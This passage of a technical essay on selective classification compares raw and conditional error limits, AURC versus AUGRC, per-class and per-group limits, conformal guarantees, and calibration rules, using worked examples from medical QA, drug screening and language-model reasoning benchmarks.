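Raw error falls as a system answers fewer problems, which could look like progress but is little evidence that the system abstains sensibly. On the competition problems, a system with an uninformative score could meet the same 5% limit by answering a random tenth of the problems, with nearly half of its answers wrong. A rise in conditional error is at least a warning that the system has started to discard its better answers.

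The fall in raw error also covers only the classifier's own mistakes. Raising the threshold may increase the total error for a group of patients if the experts who receive the extra cases do worse on them than the classifier did. This limitation applies to the setting Gu and colleagues describe, since they justify their choice of limit partly by the option of sending abstentions to a human reviewer.

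### Is the ratio itself the problem?

A related argument is that conditional error is hard to limit because it is a ratio whose denominator changes with the threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, describes this ratio as harder to limit and notes that methods that limit the expected loss over all inputs avoid it.

For a fixed target, though, multiplying by coverage removes the ratio, as in the previous section, and Wang and colleagues count answers accordingly. With ε = 1%, each of the 5,940 right answers in the example counts −0.01 and each of the 60 wrong ones counts +0.99. The sum is zero, so the system just meets the limit. Raising the threshold leaves 4,945 right answers and 55 wrong ones, so the sum rises to +5 and the system exceeds the limit.

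The remaining difficulty is that the sum rose when the threshold did, because removing a right answer takes away a −0.01 that was helping to offset the mistakes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) and Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) use the same linear form and have the same obstacle. So the argument from ratios is mostly the monotonicity argument again. Monotonicity makes it simpler to choose a threshold from labelled cases, but even that can be done without it. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the extra risk without monotonicity grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate thresholds.

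### Averaging over every threshold

Researchers often compare confidence scores without a particular threshold in mind, so they average performance over all thresholds. The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages conditional error over all coverages from 0 to 1. Traub and colleagues propose averaging raw error instead. They call the result AUGRC, where GR stands for "generalized risk", their term for raw error.

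The two averages weight confident mistakes very differently. Suppose a system ranks 20 predictions from most to least confident. The evaluator accepts the top prediction, then the top two, and so on up to all 20, and averages the error rates. If the most confident prediction is wrong, it adds 1 to the first conditional error, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third, but it adds only 1/20 to the raw error each time.

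| Position of the mistake | Amount it adds to AURC | Amount it adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| 2nd | 0.130 | 0.048 |
| 10th | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| 20th (least confident) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Moving a mistake from 1st to 2nd place lowers AURC by 0.05. Moving another mistake from 20th to 8th, a worse place for it, raises AURC by only 0.048. A score that made both changes would have a better AURC, although it ranked its mistakes worse overall. AUGRC changes by 1/400 for each place a mistake moves, so the two changes together would make it worse.

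Traub and colleagues illustrate this with three invented scores for 20 predictions. The second matches the first in accuracy and in how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the third is worse than the first on both. The second and third still have a better AURC, because the first gives very high confidence to one wrong prediction.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a large sample, AURC weights each mistake by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 for a mistake in the middle of the confidence ranking and 6.9 for one ranked above 99.9% of predictions, and it has no upper limit. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is G, which cannot exceed 1.

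AUGRC also has a simple formula. Write acc for the accuracy when the system answers everything, and AUROC for the probability that a random right prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

AUGRC is the probability that, of two cases drawn at random, the first is wrong but still accepted when the confidence of the second is the threshold. Both cases are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and the first then has the higher confidence half the time. The first is wrong and the second is right with probability acc × (1 − acc), and the first is then accepted with probability 1 − AUROC. With 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, AUGRC is 1.85%, which is the raw error averaged over all coverages. Perfect ranking would reduce it to 0.5%, and random ranking would raise it to 5%. Improving either accuracy or ranking while the other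 stays the same lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC.

Traub and colleagues tested whether this affects real comparisons by ranking 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures. The top three changed on five of the six, and repeated resampling of the test data indicated that the rankings were stable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AURC ranked one system above another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its mistakes. The better system made 446 mistakes, and a few very confident ones were enough to reverse the order. The photographs in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly be measuring errors in the test set.

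The choice of measure matters because it changes the rankings, but this doesn't establish which ranking a user should want. Zhou and colleagues know of the criticism of AURC but still treat it as the main measure, and even train models to improve it. Other researchers report both measures, as in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

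AUGRC also has a weakness when the error target is very small, because it depends mostly on thresholds that a system with such a target would never use. In the uniform example, limiting the raw error to 0.1% gives a coverage of 6.3%, and coverages up to that point contribute only about 0.025% of AUGRC. AURC gives heavy weight to the most confident mistakes, which is closer to what matters for such small targets. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the range when some coverages are irrelevant.

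They also limit their argument to comparing methods, and they accept conditional error for a system with a fixed threshold. A designer who limits either kind of error ends up with a fixed threshold, so the case for AUGRC gives little reason to prefer a raw limit once the system is in use.

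## What can a low raw error hide?

People who use a selective classifier mostly see its answers. A student who asks a medical chatbot exam questions doesn't know how many questions it has declined for other people, so a low error rate over all questions is little help in deciding whether to believe an answer. For that, the student needs the conditional error, which is the error rate among the questions the chatbot answers.

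In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic multiple-choice medical questions. Mariya ranked each model's answers by the gap between its two highest-scoring options, then calculated the error rate among the most confident 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Multiplying each error rate by coverage gives the raw error.

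| Coverage | Qwen, English: conditional error | Raw error | Qwen, Arabic: conditional error | Raw error | Jais, Arabic: conditional error | Raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 80% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 53.7% | 43.0% | 68.3% | 54.6% |
| 60% | 30.8% | 18.5% | 49.3% | 29.6% | 65.8% | 39.5% |
| 40% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 63.4% | 25.4% |
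| 20% | 9.8% | 2.0% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 54.3% | 10.9% |

When Qwen answers only its most confident fifth of the English questions, its raw error is about 2%, but nearly one answer in ten is wrong. Jais does much worse in Arabic. Its raw error falls from 69.2% to 10.9%, but answering a random fifth of the questions would have brought it down to 13.8%. More than half of the answers it still gives are wrong. (The English and Arabic questions come from different exams, so Mariya does not put the gap between them down to language.)

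The student would not have seen the problem from the model's own probabilities either. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 99% on 68.9% of the English questions, but got only 65.6% of those right.

One fair defense of raw limits is that the operator knows the coverage and can work out the conditional error. The student can do this only if the operator publishes the coverage.

Conditional error can also mislead the student, because it is an average over the answers. At 40% coverage, 21.7% of Qwen's English answers are wrong, but the error rate is 9.8% among the more confident half and about 34% among the rest.

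### Changing the rate by changing the inputs

A system that declines every input meets any limit on raw error. A less obvious way to lower the raw error is to add inputs that the system always declines. The table starts from the 10,000 inputs in the first section's example.

| Inputs | Total | Answered | Wrong | Raw error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original inputs | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.60% | 1.00% |
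| With 10,000 more that the system always declines | 20,000 | 6,000 | 60 | 0.30% | 1.00% |
| With 10,000 more that the system always gets right | 20,000 | 16,000 | 60 | 0.30% | 0.38% |

In the second row, the raw error has halved, but the answers are as error-prone as before. This can happen without any cheating. For example, if a hospital connects a faulty scanner and the system always rejects its blurred images, the system's raw error will fall.

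Adding inputs that the system declines does not change the conditional error, but adding easy inputs that it accepts lowers it, as the third row shows. The people who sent the original 10,000 inputs do not benefit, because 60 of their 6,000 answers are still wrong. A chatbot that gets 9.8% of its medical answers wrong could meet a conditional limit of 1% by also answering about nine trivial questions correctly for every medical one.

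Both limits therefore depend on the mix of inputs, so an operator that promises either one should say which mix it means. If the mix contains very different kinds of questions, a separate limit for each kind is safer than one limit for all.

### When the rare class is smaller than the error target

Suppose 0.3% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, and the programme limits raw error to 0.5%. A classifier that labels everyone "negative" meets this limit, with full coverage and a raw error of 0.3%, but in a million people it misses all 3,000 patients.

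Neither a conditional limit of 0.5% nor a coverage requirement rules this out, because a system that answers everything has full coverage and its two error rates are equal. The same problem arises in the mammogram data, where cancers make up 0.76% of the scans. A machine that cleared every scan would satisfy a 1% limit of either kind.

A little algebra shows how much protection a class gets. Write πₖ for the share of inputs that belong to class k. Wrong answers within the class cannot outnumber wrong answers overall, so under a raw limit of ε

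class-conditional error for k ≤ ε / πₖ

With ε = 0.5% and πₖ = 0.3%, the right-hand side is above 100%, so the limit gives no protection. To miss at most 5% of patients using a raw limit alone, a programme would have to set it at 5% × 0.3% = 0.015%.

The more direct remedy is to limit each class's error separately. For two classes, Jing Lei's *Classification with Confidence* (2014) sets an error limit for each class and minimizes the ambiguous region within those limits.

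Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, measured what happens with and without separate limits when software predicts the properties of candidate drugs. They used conformal prediction, a family of methods that give each input a set of labels instead of just one. The set contains every label that the model gives enough probability, and the designer uses calibration data to pick the cut-off so that, for example, 90% of sets contain the true label. (Papers on the method call that percentage "coverage", but it is a different quantity from the coverage c used here.) With two classes, a one-label set is an answer and a two-label set is an abstention.

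The table shows the share of rare-class compounds whose prediction set left out the true label, under an overall error limit of 10%. The values in the third column come from the formula above.

| Task | Rare class's share | Most the overall limit allows | Missed with one cut-off | Missed with a cut-off per class | Average set size, one cut-off → per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (enzyme inhibition) | 46% | 22% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
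| BBBP (entry to the brain) | 23% | 43% | 35.2% | 9.7% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| Tox21 (a toxicity test) | 16% | 62% | 61.1% | 10.6% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| ClinTox (toxicity in trials) | 8% | 100% | 95.8% | 5.4% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

On Tox21, the error on the rare class is almost as high as it can be while the overall error stays within the limit. On ClinTox, toxic compounds make up a smaller share of the data than the 10% error allowance, and the method identifies almost none of them. Calling every compound safe would have been right 92% of the time and met the target.

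On BBBP the overall figure was 90.2%, as promised, because the common class did better than its target and hid the shortfall in the rare class. Two quite different models, a graph neural network and a language model trained on chemical formulas, failed in the same way there.

Separate cut-offs fix the problem but lead to many more abstentions. An average set size of 1.75 means that at least three quarters of the ClinTox compounds get both labels. The extra abstentions may be worthwhile. In Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov's cost model, where a wrong confident answer costs ten times as much as a laboratory test, abstaining on the affected compounds turns a screening campaign from a net loss into a net gain.

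A classifier can meet a strict error limit for each class even when most of its positive answers are wrong. In the screening programme, a classifier that answers everyone and is wrong on 1% of the healthy people and 1% of the patients gives a wrong positive answer to 0.997% of everyone screened and a correct one to 0.297%. This means 77% of the people who receive a positive result are healthy. A programme that acts on positive results therefore also needs a limit on the error rate among those results.

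### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

An average can also hide high error in a group that cuts across the classes. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the right label. One task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a model can learn to look for the drain and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have one. These patients have not yet had treatment, as the researchers point out in an article for the Stanford AI Lab.

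Jones and colleagues divided each dataset into groups by label and misleading feature. They then took the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage and tracked its accuracy as the classifier abstained more. Accuracy here means the fraction of answers that are correct, or one minus the conditional error.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
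|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | Pleural effusion in X-rays | Chest drain or other support device | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
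| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where abstention did help the worst group, it helped the others more. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. As a result, the worst group's error rate rose from about one and a half times the next-worst group's to five times.

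Some of this gap was to be expected, since the groups had different accuracies to begin with. To account for that, the researchers compared each real classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold, but drew them at random from all the model's right and wrong predictions, regardless of group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this baseline on the worst group, where they were too confident about their mistakes.

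A theorem about margins partly explains this. A prediction's margin is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong, so abstaining below a confidence threshold of τ removes every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. The theorem applies to groups whose margins follow a symmetric distribution that meets a further condition, as bell curves do. In such a group, abstaining more makes the model's answers more accurate if it is right on at least half of the group when it never abstains, and less accurate otherwise.

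In an invented example, two groups have margins that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Before abstaining, the model is right on 84% of the strong group and 40% of the weak one. A threshold of 1 has the following effect.

| | Conditional error before | Conditional error after | Raw error before | Raw error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong group | 16% | 4% | 16% | 2% |
| Weak group | 60% | 68% | 60% | 23% |

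The raw error falls in both groups, as it always does when a higher threshold removes wrong answers, but in the weak group this hides a drop in the reliability of the remaining answers.

Jones and colleagues trained the model with group DRO, a method that optimizes for the worst-performing group, before letting it abstain. The groups then had similar accuracy at full coverage, and abstention raised accuracy in every group. The method needs a group label for every training example, which may be expensive or impossible to obtain, and someone has to know beforehand which groups matter.

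### The same choice in multiple testing

Statisticians face a similar choice of denominator when they test many hypotheses at once, such as whether each of 10,000 genes is linked to a disease. They call each reported link a "discovery", and some discoveries are false. If we treat each answer as a discovery and each wrong answer as a false discovery, the standard error rates of multiple testing also apply to the classifier. Let m be the number of inputs in a batch, R the number of answers and V the number of wrong answers.

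per-comparison error rate = E[V] / m

false discovery rate = E[V / max(R, 1)]

positive false discovery rate = E[V / R | R > 0]

The per-comparison rate is the raw error. For independent inputs and a fixed threshold, the positive false discovery rate is the conditional error, because each answer is wrong with the same probability however many answers there are. The ordinary false discovery rate sits between the two. It counts a batch with no answers as having no errors, which gives

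false discovery rate = conditional error × P(at least one answer in the batch)

In a large batch that probability is close to 1 and the distinction hardly matters, but it can matter a great deal in a small one. Suppose a system answers one input in 1,000 and half its answers are wrong, which gives a raw error of 0.05%. In batches of 100 inputs, only 9.5% of batches contain any answer, so the false discovery rate is 4.8%. A laboratory that promised a false discovery rate of 5% would keep its promise with this system, even though half the answers are wrong.

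In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) treat selective risk and the false discovery rate as the same thing when users mark each answer right or wrong. They measure it as the observed proportion of wrong answers over a run of questions. If the system declines every question, they set the rate equal to the target by convention, so the system still meets the target. They also mention earlier work on language models that limited an "un-normalized" selective risk, which is not divided by coverage.

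The multiple-testing literature also has a rate that measures how often positive results like the screening programme's are wrong. *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false selection rate that can cover all labels together or a single label. For a single label, it is the expected share of wrong answers among the answers that give that label. For "positive" in the screening example, that share is about 77%.

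### A conformal guarantee does not transfer to the answers

A conformal method with a 90% target guarantees that at least 90% of all its sets contain the true label. If a selective classifier built on this method answers when the set has one label and abstains otherwise, its answers can be right less than 90% of the time, because the guarantee covers all sets together and not the single-label sets separately.

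Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with 30 images of vehicles, aircraft and birds. Three of the 30 label sets omit the true label, which is the permitted error rate of 10%. Nine sets contain all three labels and are therefore uninformative, so the researchers drop them. A set with every label can never be wrong, so all three errors are among the remaining 21 sets, and the error rate rises to 14.3%.

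Mariya's medical questions show the same effect. With a 90% target, only 83.8% of Qwen's one-label sets were right on English questions, and 70.8% on Arabic ones. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, raised these figures to 86.7% and 78.1%, which is below 90%. The method still worked as intended, since close to 90% of all sets contained the right option in every setting.

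It does limit the raw error. A wrong one-label answer is a set that misses the true label, and at most 10% of all sets do that on average, so the raw error is at most 10%. In English, before scaling, about 30% of questions got a one-label set and 16.2% of those were wrong, which gives a raw error of about 4.9%. A user who reads "90% guaranteed" beside an answer is likely to mistake this raw limit for a conditional one.

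Li and colleagues' method chooses which sets to report so that the 10% limit applies to the reported sets. On the 30 images, it reports 21 sets of at most two labels, and two of them leave out the correct label.

### A third denominator: questions the model did not get right

Reports on language models often quote a "hallucination rate", and one widely published version uses yet another denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models. A model may decline a question, and the firm defines the rate as

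hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the measure covers only what the model does when it lacks the answer. A model that never declines and never gives a partial answer scores 100% if it makes even one mistake.

In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest effort setting, had the highest accuracy on the test, with 68% of questions right, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got 22% of questions wrong and declined or got partly right the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 4.6% wrong. The conditional error in the table excludes partly right answers.

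| | Right | Wrong (raw error) | Conditional error | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 7% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1's mistakes give a raw error of 22%, a conditional error of 24% and a hallucination rate of 69%, because each measure divides them by a different total. Gemini 4 Carbon does better on all three measures here, but they need not rank models the same way. If Fable learned the answers to half the questions it now declines or half-answers, its raw error would stay at 22% and its conditional error would fall to 23%. Its hallucination rate would rise to 81%, because the same mistakes would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

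The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%, which doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The raw error is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly, so a model with a 59% rate and 65% accuracy would be wrong on about 21% of questions.

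A model that declined all 3,000 questions would also do well on this measure. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The model would earn full credit for the hallucination component and none for accuracy.

### Adding a coverage floor

The simplest repair keeps the raw limit and adds a minimum coverage c₀. The pair then limits the conditional error as well:

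raw error ≤ ε and c ≥ c₀ together give conditional error ≤ ε / c₀

A raw limit of 2% with a coverage floor of 20% guarantees that at most 10% of answers are wrong. To promise readers that at most 1% of answers are wrong at the same floor, the operator would have to set the raw limit at 0.2%. The guarantee improves if the system answers more than the floor requires. At 50% coverage, a raw error of 2% means that 4% of answers are wrong.

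The coverage floor prevents the system from declining every input, and it exposes padding with inputs that the system always declines. Adding 10,000 such inputs to the original 10,000 lowers coverage from 60% to 30%, which would violate a floor of 50%.

Some systems cannot meet both conditions. At 20% coverage, Qwen's raw error in English is just under 2%, so it meets both. It fails in Arabic, where its raw error is 7.1%, and Jais fails in both languages, with about 9% in English and 10.9% in Arabic. Under the raw limit alone, each system could have tried to pass in these cases by answering fewer questions, and the operator might never have noticed how unreliable the answers were. An operator who responds by lowering the coverage floor to 5% allows up to 40% of the answers readers receive to be wrong, instead of 10%.

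A single floor on the share of inputs answered across the whole population can miss the same failures as a single error limit. The classifier that calls everyone "negative" answers every input and so meets any floor, which is why a rare class still needs its own error limit. Groups also need their own limits and floors, because a system can reach its overall floor by answering mostly for the groups it serves well. The weak group in the bell-curve example could not meet a raw error limit of 5% with a floor of 30%. At the threshold used there, the system answers for 33% of the group, and its wrong answers affect 23% of the whole group.

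## How is an error limit met with a finite set of labelled cases?

A designer who doesn't know the local error of any input has to choose the threshold using a calibration set of labelled cases. The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold that keeps the measured error on those cases within the target. With 1,000 cases and a raw limit of 1%, that means accepting as many answers as possible with at most 10 wrong.

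This rule gives no guarantee, because the number of mistakes varies from one calibration set to the next. A threshold with a true raw error of 1.3% lets through 13 mistakes per 1,000 cases on average, but in about a quarter of calibration sets it lets through 10 or fewer and so passes. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes makes the problem worse, because it favours thresholds at which this set happens to contain few mistakes.

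In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often the rule fails under a conditional limit of 5%. They simulated a detector, chose its threshold on 200 cases, tested it on 5,000 new ones, and repeated this 100 times. When the detector would have been wrong on 10% of inputs without abstaining, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 49% of trials. When it would have been wrong on 30%, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 73% of trials.

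### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and four co-authors published in 2024, corrects the rule for raw error. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold rises, and raw error meets this condition, as shown earlier.

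With n calibration cases, the designer takes the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input as an accepted error in advance. For n = 1,000 and ε = 1%, accepted errors can number at most 0.01 × 1,001 − 1 = 9.01, so the rule allows 9 instead of the 10 allowed by the obvious rule. If no threshold meets the condition, the system declines every input.

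When the calibration mistakes are ranked from most to least confident, the rule accepts the first nine and rejects the tenth. A new input can then become an accepted error only if the system gets it wrong and is more confident about it than about the tenth mistake, which would put it among the ten most confident mistakes in all 1,001 cases. Each of the 1,001 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability of an accepted error is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. Gu and colleagues give a more general proof by comparing the chosen threshold with the one the designer would have picked if the new case had been in the set.

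The argument does not depend on how good the confidence score is. A poor score reduces coverage, because the tenth mistake then ranks high and the system has to reject everything ranked below it.

By the same reasoning, if the obvious rule allows 10 accepted errors in 1,000 cases, the average raw error can reach 11/1,001, or 1.1%, which is only slightly above the 1% target. At a target of 0.1%, the rule allows one accepted error in 1,000 cases, and the average can reach 2/1,001, almost twice the target. At that target, conformal risk control allows no accepted errors in 1,000 cases, and with fewer than 999 cases the classifier would have to decline every case.

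### The average and the set in hand

Conformal risk control guarantees the 1% limit only on average, over both the calibration cases the designer happened to collect and the input that arrives next. Once the designer has chosen a threshold, its true raw error is fixed but unknown, and it may be above 1%.

Suppose the confidence scores have no ties and the classifier would be wrong on well over 1% of inputs if it answered everything. Then some confidence threshold gives a true raw error of exactly 1%. A calibration set of 1,000 cases has, on average, 10 mistakes above that threshold. If a set has nine or fewer, the rule places its threshold too low, which happens in about 46% of calibration sets. The true raw error typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points, so the excess is usually modest, but a hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year has close to an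 even chance of exceeding its limit all year.

A stronger guarantee requires the chosen threshold's true error to be within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, where δ is the chance of failure the designer will tolerate. For raw error, this only requires allowing fewer mistakes. With δ = 5%, the rule may accept 4 mistakes instead of 9, since the chance of finding 4 or fewer where 10 are expected is about 3%. The raw error then averages 0.5%, half of what the limit permits.

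An operator that recalibrates every week, or runs hundreds of similar classifiers, can reasonably accept an error limit that holds only on average, because error rates above the limit in some cases will be roughly offset by rates below it in others.

### A raw limit on language-model reasoning

*Pause and Reflect*, by Gu and colleagues, described earlier, uses conformal risk control to set the share of the weighted vote that a language model's answer must receive. In the main version, a separate reward model scores each chain of reasoning, and a chain's weight grows exponentially with its score. The language model needs no retraining.

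The researchers tested small open models on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MATH-Hard (the hardest level of MATH) and HotpotQA. For each model on each benchmark, they used 200 of 1,300 questions for calibration and the rest for testing. They did this with 20 random splits, and the table gives the averages. With 200 calibration questions, a 10% limit allows 19 accepted errors and a 5% limit allows 9.

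| Benchmark and model | Majority vote, no abstention: accuracy | 10% limit: raw error | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | 5% limit: raw error | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, R1-Qwen-1.5B | 82.3% | 9.4% | 95% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 80% | 94.9% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.3% | 9.8% | 75% | 87.2% | 4.9% | 63% | 92.3% |
| MATH-Hard, Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 9.4% | 55% | 83.2% | 4.6% | 45% | 90.2% |
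| MATH, Qwen3-14B | 88.0% | 10.7% | 96% | 89.0% | 5.0% | 77% | 93.5% |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is that the system raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% under majority voting to 90.1% while abstaining on fewer than 5% of the problems. Abstention accounts for only part of this gain. The weighted vote without any abstention was right on 87.4% of the problems, so weighting supplied about 5 of the 8 points.

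Average raw error stayed close to its target, exceeding it in 4 of 28 settings, by at most 0.7 percentage points. With the obvious rule, it exceeded the target in 18 settings, by at most 1.0 points. An average slightly above the target, such as the 10.7% in the last row, is compatible with the guarantee, because 20 splits of the same 1,300 questions give only a rough estimate of the average that the theorem limits.

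Individual splits varied much more. For Qwen3-14B on MATH, the raw error exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of the 20 splits and a 5% limit in 9. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with a 10% limit, the standard deviation between splits was 4.0 percentage points with 50 calibration questions and 1.1 with 500, while the average barely changed.

The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. On 35 of the 1,300 MATH questions, all 16 of Qwen3-14B's chains agreed on an answer that the automatic grader rejected. Those questions have a confidence of 100%, so any threshold that excludes them also excludes every other unanimous answer. A calibration set of 200 contains about five of them, but a 2% limit allows only three accepted errors, so the system declined every question in 90% of splits. At least 24 of the 35 rejected answers were correct, such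 as −1/4 where the answer key had −0.25.

### Why a conditional limit is harder

For conditional error, write S = 1 if the system accepts a case and 0 if not, and E = 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if right. The limit then becomes

mean of S(E − ε) ≤ 0

This is the linear form given earlier. The table shows the sum for seven calibration cases and a limit of 20%, as the threshold falls and one more case is accepted at each step.

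| Cases accepted | Latest case | Sum of S(E − ε) | Accepted errors | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | −0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | −0.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | +0.4 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | Right | +0.2 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 0.0 | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Right | −0.2 | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | +0.6 | 2 | 29% |

As the threshold falls, the count of accepted errors never decreases, but the sum goes down, up, down and up again. The limit holds with two accepted cases, fails with three or four, and holds again with five or six. A designer who picks the lowest passing threshold therefore accepts six cases, even though the stricter thresholds that accept three or four fail. The proof for raw error does not apply here because it assumes that a stricter threshold is never worse.

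With many thresholds to try, one may pass by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* analyses an extreme case in which the losses at different thresholds vary independently. Suppose 100 such thresholds all have a true risk of 1.5% against a limit of 1%. On 1,000 cases, each has about a 7% chance of appearing to meet the limit, so at least one almost certainly will. Real thresholds accept mostly the same inputs and tend to pass or fail together, which makes the problem milder.

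*LEC*, by Wang and colleagues, states a theorem that its rule keeps the conditional error within the target for any exchangeable data. Among the thresholds that pass after a small correction, the rule chooses the one that gives the most answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) disproves the theorem with an example of independent cases in which the rule's conditional error exceeds the target.

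### Repairs that hold on average

Angelopoulos assumes stability instead of monotonicity. If leaving one case out of the data hardly changes the loss at the chosen threshold, a threshold that looks safe on the calibration set will be nearly as safe on a new input. The designer estimates the possible change, β, and aims for ε − β instead of ε.

For selective classification he proves that β is at most

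2 × max(ε, 1 − ε) × E[K] / (n + 1)

To find K, the threshold is chosen using all n + 1 cases, including the new one, and then chosen again with each case left out in turn. K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking, and E[K] is the average of K over possible datasets. At most K cases can cross the threshold in each direction, and each crossing changes the loss by at most the larger of ε and 1 − ε, which gives the formula.

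With n = 1,000, E[K] = 1 and a target of 0.1%, the correction is

2 × 0.999 × 1 / 1,001 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

That margin is twice the target, so subtracting it would leave a negative error rate. With a target of 1%, the designer could still aim for 0.8%.

An E[K] of 1 is also optimistic. Suppose one in 20 cases near the threshold is a mistake. Removing an accepted mistake from the data allows another to be accepted, so the threshold moves past the next mistake and stops at the one after, about 20 places further down. The correction is then about 4 percentage points. Angelopoulos shows that K tends to be small when the running error rate crosses the target quickly as the threshold falls, and large when the rate stays near the target.

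In practice he estimates β by randomly redrawing datasets from the calibration set and measuring the change in loss. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error limit. Accuracy among the answers was slightly below the required 90% without the correction and slightly above it with the correction. The corrected rule is well motivated but not fully guaranteed, because the estimate of β has not been proved valid.

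There is a further cost when coverage is low. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that an excess of β in the mean of S(E − ε) becomes β divided by coverage in the conditional error:

conditional error ≤ ε + β / c

At 20% coverage, an excess of 0.2 points allows the conditional error to exceed its target by one point. Angelopoulos's statement for selective classification adds β without dividing it by the coverage, so its guarantee is too strong.

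*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* instead limits the designer to a fixed grid of m thresholds. The average risk then exceeds the target by at most an amount on the order of √(log m / n). With 100 thresholds, this amount is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 0.56 for 100,000. The designer can subtract it from the target in advance, but for a 1% target, the adjusted target is above zero only with more than roughly 32,000 cases. A matching lower bound shows that the rule exceeds its target by an amount of this order for some data, though the excess may be much smaller for ordinary data.

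*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* requires the error limit to hold at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. In the table of seven cases, ignoring the method's small correction for sample size, the designer could then accept only two cases instead of six. The rule removes thresholds that pass by chance, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of calibration data grows without bound. With a 15% target, the error among accepted answers averaged 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, where the system answered 46% of the questions. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, the error averaged 13.8% and the system answered 59%.

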